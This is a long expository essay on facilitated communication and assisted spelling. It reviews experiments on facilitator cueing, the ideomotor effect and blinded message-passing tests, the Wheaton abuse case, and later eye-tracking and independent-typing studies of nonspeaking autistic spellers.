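Emiko Kezuka recorded the same kind of guidance between people in *The Role of Touch in Facilitated Communication* (1997). Her main subject was J, a girl whose mother supported her typing by touching her hand, shoulder, head or sleeve. *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, which describes the study in detail, notes that J had been typing this way for more than six years and had apparently written letters, poems, essays, arithmetic and text in a foreign language. She could press the keys without help, but she never produced a message on her own.

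Some proponents of facilitated typing attributed unexpected literacy to telepathy, and Kezuka set up her tests as telepathy games. J had to type the number and suit of playing cards that the facilitator had picked at random. In some trials the facilitator touched J, and in others she held one end of a plastic rod or a ribbon attached to J's little finger. Instruments measured the force along the rod or ribbon, and electrodes recorded muscle activity in J's forearm and the facilitator's arm and shoulder.

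J answered correctly when the facilitator could see the cards. The recordings showed that when J's finger moved away from the right key, the facilitator's force on the rod held it back, and when the finger went past the key, the force pulled it in again. In slow-motion video, J made several quick movements over the keyboard before each press, as if waiting for a change in pressure. She also shifted her body to get the full weight of the facilitator's hand on her shoulder. J took an active part, but she was responding to the force, and the words came from the facilitator.

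Kezuka then tried the game with people who had no disability, and the guessing worked for them too. Some reported that their hand felt heavy when it passed the correct answer. Kezuka concluded that contact at a single point was enough to convey the answer, even through a loose ribbon pulled taut for a moment. She also saw visual cues, such as the facilitator's eyes stopping near the right answer.

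The study shows one way a facilitator's knowledge can physically enter the messages, and the trials with other people suggest that this does not depend on anything unusual about J. But it was a detailed study of one pair under artificial conditions, and J's mother had developed her technique independently of Crossley, so it does not show that every facilitator guides every letter in this way. It also does not show how much J understood, because her own thoughts had no reliable way into the messages.

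### Mistaking one's own answer for someone else's

The forces explain how a facilitator can choose the letters, but not why the facilitator thinks someone else chose them. Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998), found that ordinary people make this mistake after very little training. They showed 40 college students a commercial training video and asked them to facilitate for a woman whom they described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but who was working with the researchers. All 40 produced messages that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited her with everything.

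The students had received background information about the woman, most of which she did not know. In 89% of cases the messages matched that information. She could not have been the source of those details, so the students must have supplied them. A pendulum tends to swing the way its holder imagines, and students who responded more strongly in a pendulum test also responded more in the typing task. That correlation supports the ideomotor explanation. Information about the controversy over facilitated communication did not affect the results.

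Wegner and colleagues doubted that ideomotor movements fully explained the messages, because such movements tend to be small and facilitators were producing essays. They proposed that facilitators compose messages much as anyone composes a sentence, but misjudge who is doing it. On this view, people can only infer that an action is theirs, based on what they were thinking and who else might have acted. This inference can go wrong when two people have their hands on the same keyboard. Wegner and colleagues therefore studied how people produce the answers separately from how they come to credit them to someone else.

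For the first part, they asked 64 Harvard students to answer yes/no questions at random. Some questions were easy ("Does a triangle have 3 sides?") and others were hard. Random answers would be right half the time, but the students got 82% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones right. They were partly aware of this, guessing that they had got 70% right overall, when the true figure was 74%. Passengers waiting for trains in Boston were no better at answering randomly and got 90% of the easy questions right. Offering another group of students a $50 prize for the most random answers did not help them, but it did make them think they had succeeded. They estimated that they had got 52% right, when the true figure was 64%.

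The students could have answered at random by tossing a coin, or by deciding on a sequence before they heard the questions. Wegner and colleagues note that although none of the incentives they tried worked, others might. Still, people who try to keep their knowledge out of their answers evidently find it difficult, and facilitators are trying to do the same thing.

The next experiments added a partner. A student placed two fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner rested two fingers on top. The student was asked to sense which key the partner wanted to press from the partner's unconscious muscle movements. But the partner was working for the experimenters and heard only prompts to answer, not the questions. The 19 students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. Every student gave the partner some credit for the answers, 36% on average, although the partner had contributed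 nothing to them.

The students' beliefs about facilitated communication affected how much influence they attributed to the partner. In a further experiment with 66 students, some watched a film edited to present the method as a widely accepted innovation, and others watched one that debunked it. Those who saw the favourable film attributed 41% of the influence to the partner, compared with 24% in the other group. They were also more likely to say that they had felt a pulse in the partner's finger just before they responded, although the partner had no reason to move. The films did not affect how often the students were right, so knowing the case against the method did not keep their own knowledge out of the answers.

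Physical contact was not necessary either. Students who just sat near the partner and tried to empathize got 94% of the easy questions right and still gave the partner 32% of the credit. Students who touched the partner's fingers gave 43%, but the difference was only marginally significant. This result matters for any inferrer who imagines what another person would say.

These percentages call for some caution, because the experimenters had told the students that the partner was trying to answer, and someone who is unsure will rarely choose zero on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the students also thought they had contributed more than the partner, whereas real facilitators often credit the other person with everything, as did most of the students Burgess and colleagues tested. The difference may arise because facilitators watch sentences form on the screen, while Wegner and colleagues gave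 their students no sign that the answers were correct.

### How a word confirms itself

The findings fit together into a loop. Suppose a facilitator is holding the wrist of a man whose finger has touched W and then A. It is a hot afternoon, and the facilitator thinks of "water". As the man's finger drifts over the keyboard, the facilitator's hand tenses slightly when the finger moves away from T and relaxes when it comes back, and the finger comes down on T.

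Timing can have the same effect. Facilitators are supposed to help draw the arm back after each letter, and doing so a moment earlier or later affects which letter the finger touches. Like Hans's questioner, the facilitator only has to react when the expected answer comes up.

Now the screen reads "WAT", and "water" seems much more likely. The facilitator expects E more strongly than they expected T, so their hand has a clearer target. E and R follow. The word is spelled correctly and suits a hot afternoon, so the facilitator brings a glass of water, and the man drinks it. He might have drunk it anyway, but the facilitator takes this as proof that he asked for it. The next time he touches W, "water" comes to the facilitator's mind sooner, and they have more reason to think he can spell it.

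Small pushes can add up to long messages because an ideomotor movement only has to favour one letter, and the facilitator's ordinary knowledge of language supplies the rest. Some of the help is open. Wegner and colleagues report that facilitators describe typing the first letters of a word to get the person started, or finishing a word once they understand the gist. They cite a 1998 book by Diane Twachtman-Cullen, who observed facilitation closely and found a startling amount of open help. Afterwards, a facilitator who finished a word may remember only having followed the other person's lead.

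Experiments have tested the parts of this loop better than the whole. Kezuka measured the guiding force. Wegner and colleagues showed that belief affects who gets the credit, but only predicted that seeing successful words would strengthen the belief further. It very likely does, because the mistake in reasoning is so easy to make.

If the man were pointing at random among 26 letters, he would hit T, E and R in order about once in 17,576 attempts (26 × 26 × 26). If he wanted to spell "water", he would hit them nearly every time. A facilitator who considers only those two explanations will see odds of more than 17,000 to 1 that he is spelling. But if the facilitator's hand is guiding him towards "water", the same letters are just as likely. The likelihood ratio between his spelling the word and the facilitator's spelling it is about 1, so the letters provide no evidence about which of them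 is doing it.

Longer messages make it easier to mistake the facilitator's words for the person's. A page of fluent prose can't be the result of random pointing, but the facilitator could have written it. Poetry, humour or a distinctive way of putting things may seem to express the person's own character, but they are evidence about who wrote the message only if the facilitator could not have produced them.

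### Why good faith and experience do not help

Faraday described the table-turners he met as "most honourable and candid", and he had no reason to think they were pushing on purpose. Their honesty could not prevent the error, because they believed what they reported. It may even be harder to feel one's own contribution than someone else's. In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2018), Ouija board players usually underestimated how much they contributed to the board's answers. Marc Andersen, one of the researchers, compares this to eating popcorn at the cinema, where other people's rustling is annoying but one's own seems quiet. The brain suppresses sensations caused by a person's own actions, and Andersen suggests that this may be part of what goes wrong in facilitated communication.

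Biklen argued that facilitators' cues effectively disappear with time. According to *Acting as if FC works*, controlled tests do not support him, since facilitators with months or years of experience still failed them. The facilitator in Kerrin and colleagues' classroom study was a speech-language pathologist with about 16 years of experience with severe language disorders, though she had not facilitated for these two students before. Their answers still depended on whether she could see the question. Kezuka thought practice could hide the helper's influence. A helper may begin with obvious pressure on the wrist and need less and less as the other person learns to respond. After a few years, neither the helper nor an onlooker may notice any pressure, and they may mistake the change for growing independence.

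Dog handlers are professionally trained and, unlike facilitators, work with a partner who can undoubtedly detect the target. In 2011 Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested 18 law-enforcement teams that search for drugs or explosives. Each team made eight short searches in places that contained neither, so every alert was a mistake. In half the searches, a piece of paper marked a spot, and the researchers had told the handlers that it showed where the scent was. In some searches they also hid sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs. UC Davis Health (2011) reports more than 200 false alerts.

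The handlers' beliefs seem to have affected where the alerts occurred more than how many there were. Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* quotes the study's finding that the total number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but that more occurred at the spots marked with paper, where handlers believed there was something to find, than at the hidden food and toys that interested the dogs.

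Dog handlers criticized the study, and some disliked the comparison with Hans. "This isn't about circus horses," one critic, Rispoli, said in *Study: Police K-9s Can be Misled by Handlers*. Lit, who had worked as a handler, agreed that the experiment had limits and recommended filming future ones. Without video, it is hard to tell whether a handler cued the dog or reported an alert that the dog never gave. Both would be handler errors, but training the dog might help with only the first problem, by teaching it to ignore cues.

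Later researchers have seen handlers steer their dogs. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* describes handlers who hurry past places where they expect nothing and linger where they expect a target, and notes that letting the dog off the lead does not remove every cue. *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, a 2026 field study of a dog trained to find adders, describes a search that was meant to be double-blind. The handler unintentionally directed the dog to the snake's location, probably because of what they knew from earlier surveys, so the researchers could not count the find as an independent success.

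According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, some courts have rejected arguments about cueing on the grounds that only the handler, whose influence is in question, can reliably say whether a dog has alerted. Facilitators have similar authority because they know the person they help well and can say what the typing felt like. But all these experiments give us reason to distrust that feeling. Von Osten knew Hans better than anyone, and according to Wegner and colleagues, he kept denying his influence even after Pfungst explained it.

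Faraday could correct his sitters by showing them a pointer that responded to their own hands, but a facilitator sees only the letters, which look the same whoever chose them. Even a perfect display of the forces from the facilitator's hand might miss cues such as a glance or a well-timed pause. Pfungst's simpler solution was to use questioners who did not know the answer and so could not reveal it, whatever cues they gave.

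## Blinded message-passing tests

Message-passing tests apply Pfungst's solution to a disabled person and a facilitator. The tester gives the person information that the facilitator lacks and checks whether it appears in the typed text. Everyday conversation rarely provides this check, because the two usually know the same things. If a facilitator and a child have both just had soup for lunch and the child's finger spells "soup", either of them could have chosen the word.

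### How the test works

The tester seats the person and the facilitator in their usual places, with their usual keyboard, and puts up a screen so that each sees only their own picture. In some trials both see the same picture, such as a cup. In others the pictures differ, so that the person sees a cup, for example, and the facilitator sees a shoe. The tester mixes the two kinds of trial without announcing which is coming. In each trial, the person types the name of their picture with the facilitator's usual support. Someone who does not know what either of them saw writes down the letters, and a judge later compares the word with both pictures.

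The matched trials show whether the pair can produce a word in this room with these pictures. If they can't, failing the other trials means little. In a mismatched trial where the person sees a cup and the facilitator sees a shoe, the answer "cup" suggests that the person chose the word, and "shoe" suggests that the facilitator did. An answer such as "table" doesn't indicate who chose it.

In a simpler variant, the facilitator is given no information and closes their eyes or leaves the room while the person looks. This is easy to arrange, but a failure is harder to interpret, because a string of nonsense could come from a person who is struggling or from a facilitator who doesn't know the answer.

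For spoken questions, the tester can give the facilitator headphones that play masking noise or a different question. In 1993, Hudson, Melita and Arnold played the facilitator different questions when testing a person whose facilitated messages had accused relatives of abuse. *Controlled Studies*, a bibliography compiled by opponents of facilitated communication, reports that whether the answers were correct depended on what the facilitator had heard.

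In another version of the test, the person does something while the facilitator is away and then types about it, which is closer to ordinary conversation than naming pictures. Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994) tested seven students this way. They gave the facilitators accurate or inaccurate information about the activity, and the inaccurate information served the same purpose as a mismatched picture. The gold standard, according to Hemsley and colleagues, is to shield each partner from what the other has seen or heard.

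### Reading the answers

Take an invented test with ten mismatched trials. The typed word matches the person's picture 0 times, the helper's picture 8 times and neither picture 2 times. Four explanations predict different counts:

| Explanation | Person's picture | Helper's picture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chooses the words | Most | Only by luck | A few |
| The person chooses the words but is too anxious to get them right | Few or none | Only by luck | Most |
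| The finger lands on letters at random | Almost none | Almost none | Nearly all |
| The helper chooses the words | Only by luck | Most | A few |
| **Invented result** | **0** | **8** | **2** |

The 0 counts heavily against the first explanation but is consistent with the other three. The 2 would be unsurprising whether the person or the helper was choosing the words. Only the 8 points specifically to the helper, because a person who has not seen the helper's pictures can name them only by luck.

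Luck is very unlikely to produce that many matches. Suppose the tester uses 20 familiar pictures, and an anxious person types the name of one of them at random each time. On average, the person would name the helper's picture in one trial out of 20, and would get eight or more matches in ten trials about once in 600 million tests.

Supporters of facilitated communication often blame test anxiety for the failures. Anxious people may go blank, press the wrong keys or refuse to continue, but anxiety can't explain typed answers that match what only the helper was shown, because the person being helped couldn't see it.

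A defender could explain the 8 by saying that the person really does the typing at home but freezes during the test, and the facilitator unknowingly fills the gap. But that would mean this facilitator can write whole words without noticing, and nobody could then tell which of the messages at home were written the same way. The pair would still need to pass some test before anyone could rely on their messages.

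To reduce anxiety, Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) tested seven people in natural settings with facilitators they knew, and ended a session if someone seemed anxious. According to *Controlled Studies*, the facilitators still controlled the typing, and the researchers concluded that anxiety did not contribute to the failures.

### The Wheaton case

A message-passing test settled the case of Betsy Wheaton, the teenager whose facilitated messages accused her family of sexual abuse. Phil Worden, the guardian ad litem, represented the children's interests in court. He worried about sending the children back to an abusive home on a legal technicality, and equally about putting a family through this because of messages that were not real. He wanted "a clean, simple and fairly quick way" to find out whether the messages came from the children.

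Boynton, the facilitator, recounts in *What Happens when FC-Generated Allegations of Abuse Get to Court?* that Worden persuaded the court to order a controlled test. Howard Shane, who ran a centre for communication technology at Boston Children's Hospital, carried it out. Every correct answer matched what Boynton had seen, so no message contained anything that only Wheaton knew. The authorities dropped the charges. Worden, who watched the testing, called the result "so clear and so unmistakable" in *Prisoners of Silence*, a 1993 FRONTLINE television documentary.

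Shane only had to know what Betsy and Boynton had each seen. He did not have to establish what had happened in the Wheaton home, how intelligent Betsy was or whether Boynton was honest.

Courts do not always accept such a result. Boynton describes a 2025 case in Northern Cyprus in which a mother facilitated messages from her son that accused his father, her former husband, of abuse. The court arranged a test with three questions that the boy could answer and his mother could not, and the typing did not produce the answers. A second judge then watched them type and decided that the messages were real. The court found the father guilty and sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and Boynton understood that he was appealing. A test with more than three questions would have been better, but watching a session could not make up for the short test, since the typing can look the same whichever of the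 two is choosing the letters.

### Larger studies

The staff of the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, ran a test because they expected it to prove that the method worked. Ray Paglieri, who directed the centre's autism programme, told FRONTLINE that he had thought many, perhaps all, of the people there might have normal intelligence. He published the study in 1993 with Wheeler, Jacobson and Schwartz.

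*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website run by opponents of the method, describes the study in detail. The researchers tested 12 people with autism and nine facilitators who firmly believed in the method. According to the facilitators, all 12 could reliably type at least single words, and nine had regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. In some trials, only the person with autism saw a picture. In others, the facilitator also saw a picture, either the same one or a different one. The person with autism also tried typing without physical contact.

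In 180 trials, judges unfamiliar with the method found no clear case in which a typed answer matched a picture that only the person had seen. Some answers were unintelligible, some matched the facilitator's picture, and some were real words unrelated to the person's picture.

Some supporters object that a test signals distrust, which could matter a lot if typing depends on the relationship. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* describes the partner as giving emotional support and help with attention as well as steadying an arm. At O.D. Heck, however, the facilitators told the participants that the aim was to show others that the typing was real and the words were their own. They let participants get used to the room beforehand, kept the sessions short and allowed breaks. The participants kept typing, and the pairs produced spontaneous messages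 between tasks. Loss of trust might make someone stop cooperating, but, like anxiety, it can't explain how they would know what the facilitator saw.

Another objection is that researchers may have tested the wrong pairs. In *Authorship in facilitated communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) therefore tested every regular user at the only two schools reported to use the method regularly in a Finnish city of about 200,000. The 11 children had used it for one to three years. School staff thought six of them had normal or even superior intelligence, based on what they had typed. The staff also selected the facilitators they considered most successful.

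The researchers tried to make the sessions feel like ordinary speech therapy. The school's own speech therapist, who already knew the children, ran them without screens. She held papers out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes while the child looked. The results depended heavily on what the facilitator knew:

| Task | What the facilitator saw | Answers that fitted the child's item | Answers that contained something from the facilitator's item |
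|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | The same object | 63 of 72 | Same item |
| Name an object | Nothing | 1 of 41 | No item |
| Name a picture | A different picture | 0 of 34 | 13 of 34 |
| Describe a picture | One word loosely related to it | 0 of 35 | 14 of 35 |
| Read and type a short text | The same text | 18 of 28 | Same item |
| Read and type a short text | A different text | 2 of 72 | 35 of 72 |

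Many of the remaining answers were nonsense. In eight more attempts, the children had to type their own names while the facilitator's eyes were closed, and none succeeded. The therapist then secretly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, and the others kept tapping the blank side with their facilitators' help.

The picture descriptions show how a facilitator can build a message from a single word. One picture showed a rabbit asleep in a cage, and the facilitators received only the word "sleeps". Four of the eight answers contained that word, and none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. Three of them described a girl sleeping, and one child typed that she was in bed and it was night. The facilitators probably added a sleeper and a bed from their own expectations.

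Biklen had suggested that users might know what they see but have trouble finding the exact word on command. Saloviita and colleagues allowed for this by accepting approximate spellings and similar words, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife. The children could also describe a picture in their own words, which should have been easier than naming it, but none of their descriptions was right.

Trouble finding words is an even weaker explanation for the object-naming results. When the facilitators' eyes were closed, the typed answers almost never named the ball, doll, toy car or watch. When the facilitators could see the same objects, 83% of the answers were right. A child who cannot find the word "ball" should have the same trouble whether or not the facilitator can see the ball. Vazquez (1995) examined the same explanation by turning the test into a game for three people with autism. *Controlled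 Studies* reports no typing without the facilitator's cues in five months of repeated testing.

Asking facilitators to close their eyes is less secure than using a screen, because a facilitator might peek or open their eyes too soon. The therapist did not see anyone do so, and either lapse would have produced more correct answers. Even so, the children's information seemed to come through in only three of the 190 attempts where the facilitator did not know the answer or could not see the keyboard. One was "pocketknife", which the facilitator could have guessed because the therapist had used one before. The same pair had just typed "pocketknife" for a ball. Another child received the text "a boy eats" and typed something like "boy boy yes drives", which the researchers counted as partly correct. The third answer, "watch", came only after the child had typed "end of writing" and the therapist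 had asked him to go on.

The researchers tested every user at the two schools, which removes the suspicion that they picked weak cases, but 11 children are too few to rule out rare exceptions. If one in ten users elsewhere could pass, about 31% of groups of 11 would include no one who could. Anyone who might be an exception therefore needs to be tested individually.

### Studies that reported some success

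A few studies did seem to find messages that came from the disabled person. *Controlled Studies* lists two of the seven students tested by Simon and colleagues in 1994, two of the eight people tested by Crews and colleagues in 1995, and three of the 18 in a 1993 conference paper by Marks, Conrad and Hart. It marks the 1993 and 1994 results as questionable and notes that Crews and colleagues had not ruled out other explanations. When Simon and colleagues retested one of their students in 1996, none of the trials produced a valid facilitated message.

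Supporters often cite a larger study by Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996). In ten classrooms, a recorder showed words to 43 students while the facilitators were out of the room. Each facilitator then came in and asked the student to type the word. In about 3,800 attempts over six weeks, some students passed on the right words. The researchers concluded that extensive practice with the test itself may help, and that a lack of practice could partly explain earlier failures.

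*Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a critique from the same opponents' website, points out two gaps in the controls. The facilitators had access to the 100-word list the researchers chose from, and the recorder, who knew the word, was in the room during the typing. Cardinal told the critic in 2025 that the researchers had not intended the study to prove authorship.

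A facilitator who knew the list and picked a word at random would be right only once in 100 attempts, or about 38 times in 3,800. But knowing the list makes any other clue much more useful. If the student's finger lands on B and only six words on the list begin with B, the facilitator has a one in six chance of completing the right word. Some information would then have come from the student, but far less than the finished word suggests. *Controlled Studies* reports that in a smaller test by Cabay (1994), facilitators who knew the pool of items but not the one presented got 19% of the answers right.

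The recorder is a more serious problem. Like the keeper who stood near Hans during the weekday questions, a recorder who knows the word could reveal it, for instance by looking up or starting to write when the right letter comes. Nobody has shown that this happened in the 1996 study, but it cannot be ruled out given the study's design.

Practice might help people who find the test unfamiliar, but it would also give facilitators more time to learn a recorder's habits. A better test would hide the word list from both facilitators and recorders. Giving facilitators different words from the students would also help, because the facilitators' influence would then show up in the wrong answers. If students still passed on their own words under those conditions, the case for practice would be much stronger.

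The later reviews did not find these successes convincing. Mostert (2001), in *Facilitated communication since 1995*, examined work published after the main earlier reviews and rejected the claims of two studies that reported success with controls. Schlosser and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitated communication and authorship*, considered only experimental data on who wrote the messages and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley and colleagues then found 18 relevant papers published from 2014 to 2018, none of which tested authorship.

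That last result means that nobody had published a new test in those years, not that new tests had failed, so the 2018 conclusion still rested on the earlier experiments. New tests may be hard to arrange. Boynton reports that facilitators now hear that taking part is unethical, and that some would rather drop an accusation of abuse than submit to a test.

Saloviita and colleagues noticed that a study's conclusion depended largely on its method. Since 1999, every study with controlled message-passing trials had produced evidence against facilitated communication, while researchers who only observed the typing or analysed the texts had all claimed to find support for it.

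### What a pass or a fail would show

A pass would show that information known only to the person had reached the message. With 20 pictures, guessing would produce five or more correct answers out of ten only about once in 16,000 tests. Someone who went blank half the time could still provide strong evidence, so tests can allow generously for anxiety and trouble finding words.

A pass does not prove that the person wrote every other message. Someone might convey the word "cup" and the facilitator might expand it into a paragraph about missing their grandmother's kitchen. The tester should therefore use the same kind of message as the ones in question. For instance, before anyone relies on typed accounts of events, the person should be able to report several events that the facilitator did not witness. A different facilitator would need a separate test, because a pass applies only to the pair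 who took it.

A failed test shows that the person's information did not get through this channel under these conditions. If the facilitator's answers appear instead, it also shows that the words came from the facilitator. It does not show that the person has nothing to say or cannot understand language. For two of the Finnish children, the help itself was getting in the way. One typed only nonsense with a facilitator but could write without help that a teddy bear was eating honey. The other could write his own name with a pen, but when he typed it with a facilitator whose eyes were closed, none of its five letters appeared.

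A failed test is a reason to look for another way to communicate. In the 1996 retest by Simon and colleagues, the student also used the Picture Exchange Communication System, in which people communicate by handing over pictures. *Controlled Studies* records that the student was right every time with the pictures and preferred them to facilitated typing.

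## Whether indirect evidence can replace a blinded test

In *assisted spelling*, a partner holds up a letter board or keyboard and a disabled person, the *speller*, points to the letters. Supporters argue that the failures of facilitated communication do not apply to these newer methods, because the partner no longer touches the speller. But the partner can still influence the speller in other ways. Researchers have published no adequate blinded test of these methods, so the debate has turned to indirect evidence, such as where spellers look, how fast they point and whether they later type alone.

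### Cues that remain without touch

Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the *Rapid Prompting Method* in India to teach her autistic son Tito to communicate. Elizabeth Vosseller, a former speech-language pathologist who trained under Mukhopadhyay, later founded *Spelling to Communicate*. *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that Spelling to Communicate has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

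The article describes a session with Ally Betchan, a 22-year-old who does not speak. Mukhopadhyay asked her to make up a story, and she spelled "DONNA KNOWS" and then seemed to get stuck. Ally then spelled "CARING HURTS" as Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped under the board or leaned toward a letter.

The Transmitter describes a session in which Mukhopadhyay offered a speller named Aulton "S" for science or "P" for poetry. His finger landed on Q and then on P. She did not count the Q and told him that P was right. She then shifted the board to bring the O closer to his finger and told him to keep going.

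Both founders acknowledge that partners can steer the spelling, and Mukhopadhyay says she often sees enthusiastic parents do it. Yet both have declined blinded tests, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism*. Public money may depend on whether the methods work. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed two spellers to a federal autism panel, and one of them, Elizabeth Bonker, wants government agencies to pay for training.

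### The supporters' case

Many autistic people have trouble controlling their movements. Supporters argue that someone may understand a question but be unable to speak the answer, so other people mistake a motor problem for a lack of understanding. On this view, the partner helps the speller stay calm and attentive while they learn to control their pointing.

Supporters also say that people should *presume competence*. Vosseller points out that people used to dismiss deaf people as cognitively impaired. Strauss (2026) argues in *Why Wouldn’t You Try It?* that the danger is in not believing in spelling. Prizant (2026) describes in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* how a speech-language pathologist who first encountered facilitated communication in 1991 gradually changed his mind.

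Presuming competence is a good rule for treating people. A teacher can talk to a nonspeaking student as an intelligent adult and do little harm if that assumption is too optimistic. But presuming competence doesn't show who wrote a message, since a student who understands everything may still have a partner who chooses the letters.

Many supporters find blinded tests stressful and demeaning, and Bonker said that calls for them show a lack of respect for disabled people. In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) also object that a message-passing test may demand an unfamiliar skill. Nonspeaking children lack the years of practice that talking children get in telling adults things the adults don't know, and their spelling lessons use material the partner already knows.

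Neither test anxiety nor an unfamiliar task can explain answers that match the partner's picture. The objection that the task was unfamiliar also fits poorly with the study's data. When the assistant asked one participant what he had to wait for, he spelled that the world was waiting on him, "not the other way around". If those words were his, he was already telling his partner something she did not know.

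### Tracking the speller's eyes

Jaswal and colleagues studied nine nonspeaking autistic people, aged about 15 to 26, whom staff at a training centre had picked as skilled users of a letter board. The participants wore glasses with cameras that recorded where they looked. One assistant worked with all nine. She read aloud a lesson about the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, asked 24 questions and held the board while they answered.

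Participants typically took about a second to move from one letter to the next, and 94% of the letters fitted the words they ended up spelling. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead. Like fluent typists, they were slower to begin a new word than to continue one, and faster with letter pairs that are common in English.

Jaswal and colleagues concluded that cueing was unlikely. For every letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 possibilities, and the speller would have to notice the signal, decode it and act on it. They expected this to be slow and error-prone.

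But a cue does not need to single out one letter from 26 if the speller already has some idea of what comes next. Choosing among 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7 bits of information, but someone who has spelled "SUNFL" in answer to a question about flowers needs hardly any help to find the O. If familiar spelling patterns leave two candidates, the cue has to carry only one bit, which a slight movement of the board or a change of voice could provide. The participants' speed with common letter pairs suggests that they had learned such patterns.

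Half a second is also long enough for a simple reaction. Hans the horse reacted to his questioners' head movements about that fast, although he only had to stop tapping rather than choose a letter.

The pauses between words could come from either person, because an assistant who is thinking of the words may also pause between them. *Rhythm and music for promoting sensorimotor organization in autism*, which is sympathetic to spelling, describes practitioners who use a rhythmic voice to prompt spellers to start and to continue from letter to letter. In the eye-tracking study, the assistant sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished spelling it. Jaswal and colleagues compare this to speaking people completing each other's sentences. Completing someone's sentence is harmless when that person can object, but it makes it harder to tell whose word it was.

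The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research* reports two objections from Katharine Beals of Drexel University, a prominent critic. She asks why a message-passing test would make participants too anxious when eye-tracking headgear did not. She also argues that, since all but one participant could say short phrases or sentences, they should have been able to speak the sophisticated answers they spelled. The second objection is weaker, because a motor problem might allow someone to say a practised phrase but not a new sentence.

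The recordings are evidence against the idea that the assistant moved the board under a passive finger. This evidence is much stronger for the participant who looked at 99% of the correct letters before touching them than for the one who looked first at 32%. But a speller following a cue may also look at a letter before touching it.

The study would have tested authorship if someone else had read the lesson and asked the questions while the assistant wore headphones. This would have been a small change, since the participants could have kept the same room, board and familiar partner.

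### Tapping letters without a partner

In *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, 31 nonspeaking autistic teenagers and adults worked without a partner, tapping letters or symbols as they lit up on an iPad that nobody held. Before some trials, the experimenter announced a sentence, such as "I should water the backyard today", and its letters then lit up in order. Someone who can spell could predict the next letter and reach it sooner.

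As a group, the participants were several tens of milliseconds faster on these trials than on trials with nonsense symbols or backwards sentences. Sixteen of the 31 showed the pattern individually. The University of Virginia's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak* describes this as responding the way a literate person would. The participants also paused slightly before new words and tapped common letter pairs faster.

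Beals offers a different explanation in *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*. The participants might have learned which letters tend to follow one another without knowing what the words meant. All but two had practiced with letter boards for at least two years, and the iPad used the same letter layout. Jaswal and colleagues thought they had ruled this out because common letter pairs gave no advantage in the backwards sentences. Beals replies that a string like "yadotdraykcab" is so unlike English that anyone used to English spelling would stop relying on familiar letter patterns.

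She also points out that the researchers never lit up the letters of a sentence without first reading it aloud. If participants were just as fast without hearing the sentence, they were probably predicting each letter from the ones before it. If hearing it made them faster, they were probably turning speech into spelling, which still would not show that they understood the sentence.

Jaswal says that the study was not meant to authenticate any method of communication. Because the study involved no partner who could give cues, it is fairly good evidence that some nonspeaking people know more about spelling than others assume. But a person who can spell may still follow a partner's cues when the partner holds the board. The result also weakens the argument from the eye-tracking study, because a speller who can predict the next letter needs less of a cue.

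### When a proxy counts as evidence

Gaze and timing are proxies for authorship. They are evidence that the speller is the author only if they would be different when the partner chooses the words. The participants in the eye-tracking study looked first at 71% of the correct letters. Suppose a cued speller would do so only 30% of the time. Each look would then favour the speller's authorship by a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If a cued speller would also look first 71% of the time, the ratio would be 1, and even thousands of looks would provide no evidence.

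Jaswal and colleagues compared the spellers' gaze with simulated random looking. This shows that the looks were not random, but it does not show who chose the letters. In a better comparison, researchers would show a word only to the partner, ask the speller to spell it, and record gaze and timing. On Jaswal's account, the spelling should be slow and full of errors. If it were, fluent spelling in ordinary sessions would be much stronger evidence that the speller is the author. If spellers produced the partner's word as fluently as any other, fluency would not be evidence of authorship at all.

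*The Telepathy Tapes*, a popular podcast, accidentally came close to running this comparison. KFF Health News reports that the spellers typed what their partners had seen. The podcast presented this as telepathy, but cues from the partners would explain it just as well. Although the podcast was not a controlled experiment, its demonstrations are a reason not to assume that cueing is too difficult.

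Other proxies need similar comparisons:

| Proxy | How it could arise if the partner is the author | What would make it evidence of the speller's authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a letter before pointing | The speller looks where a cue directs them | The speller rarely does this for words that only the partner knows |
| Pausing between words and moving quickly through common letter pairs | The partner is a fluent speller and sets the pace | The pattern disappears when only the partner knows the word |
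| A distinctive writing style | The partner writes as they imagine the speller would | The style stays the same with new partners who have not read the speller's earlier messages |
| Later typing alone | The partner wrote the earlier messages before the speller learned to type | The speller can repeat the earlier kind of message with nobody present who could give cues |

### Spellers who learn to type alone

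Independent typing can be much better evidence than gaze or style. If someone answers an unrehearsed question on a keyboard nobody is holding, with nobody nearby who could prompt them, the words are theirs. Tito Mukhopadhyay, the best-known example, started with a letter board and moved on to writing and typing on his own.

Such cases appear to be rare. Soma Mukhopadhyay told the New York Times, as reported in the Oman Observer, that only about 15 of the thousands of nonspeakers she had trained went on to write or type on a keyboard by themselves. Even if she had trained only 2,000 people, that would be less than 1%. Jaswal told KFF Health News that he had met a couple of hundred spellers and that only a handful could type independently.

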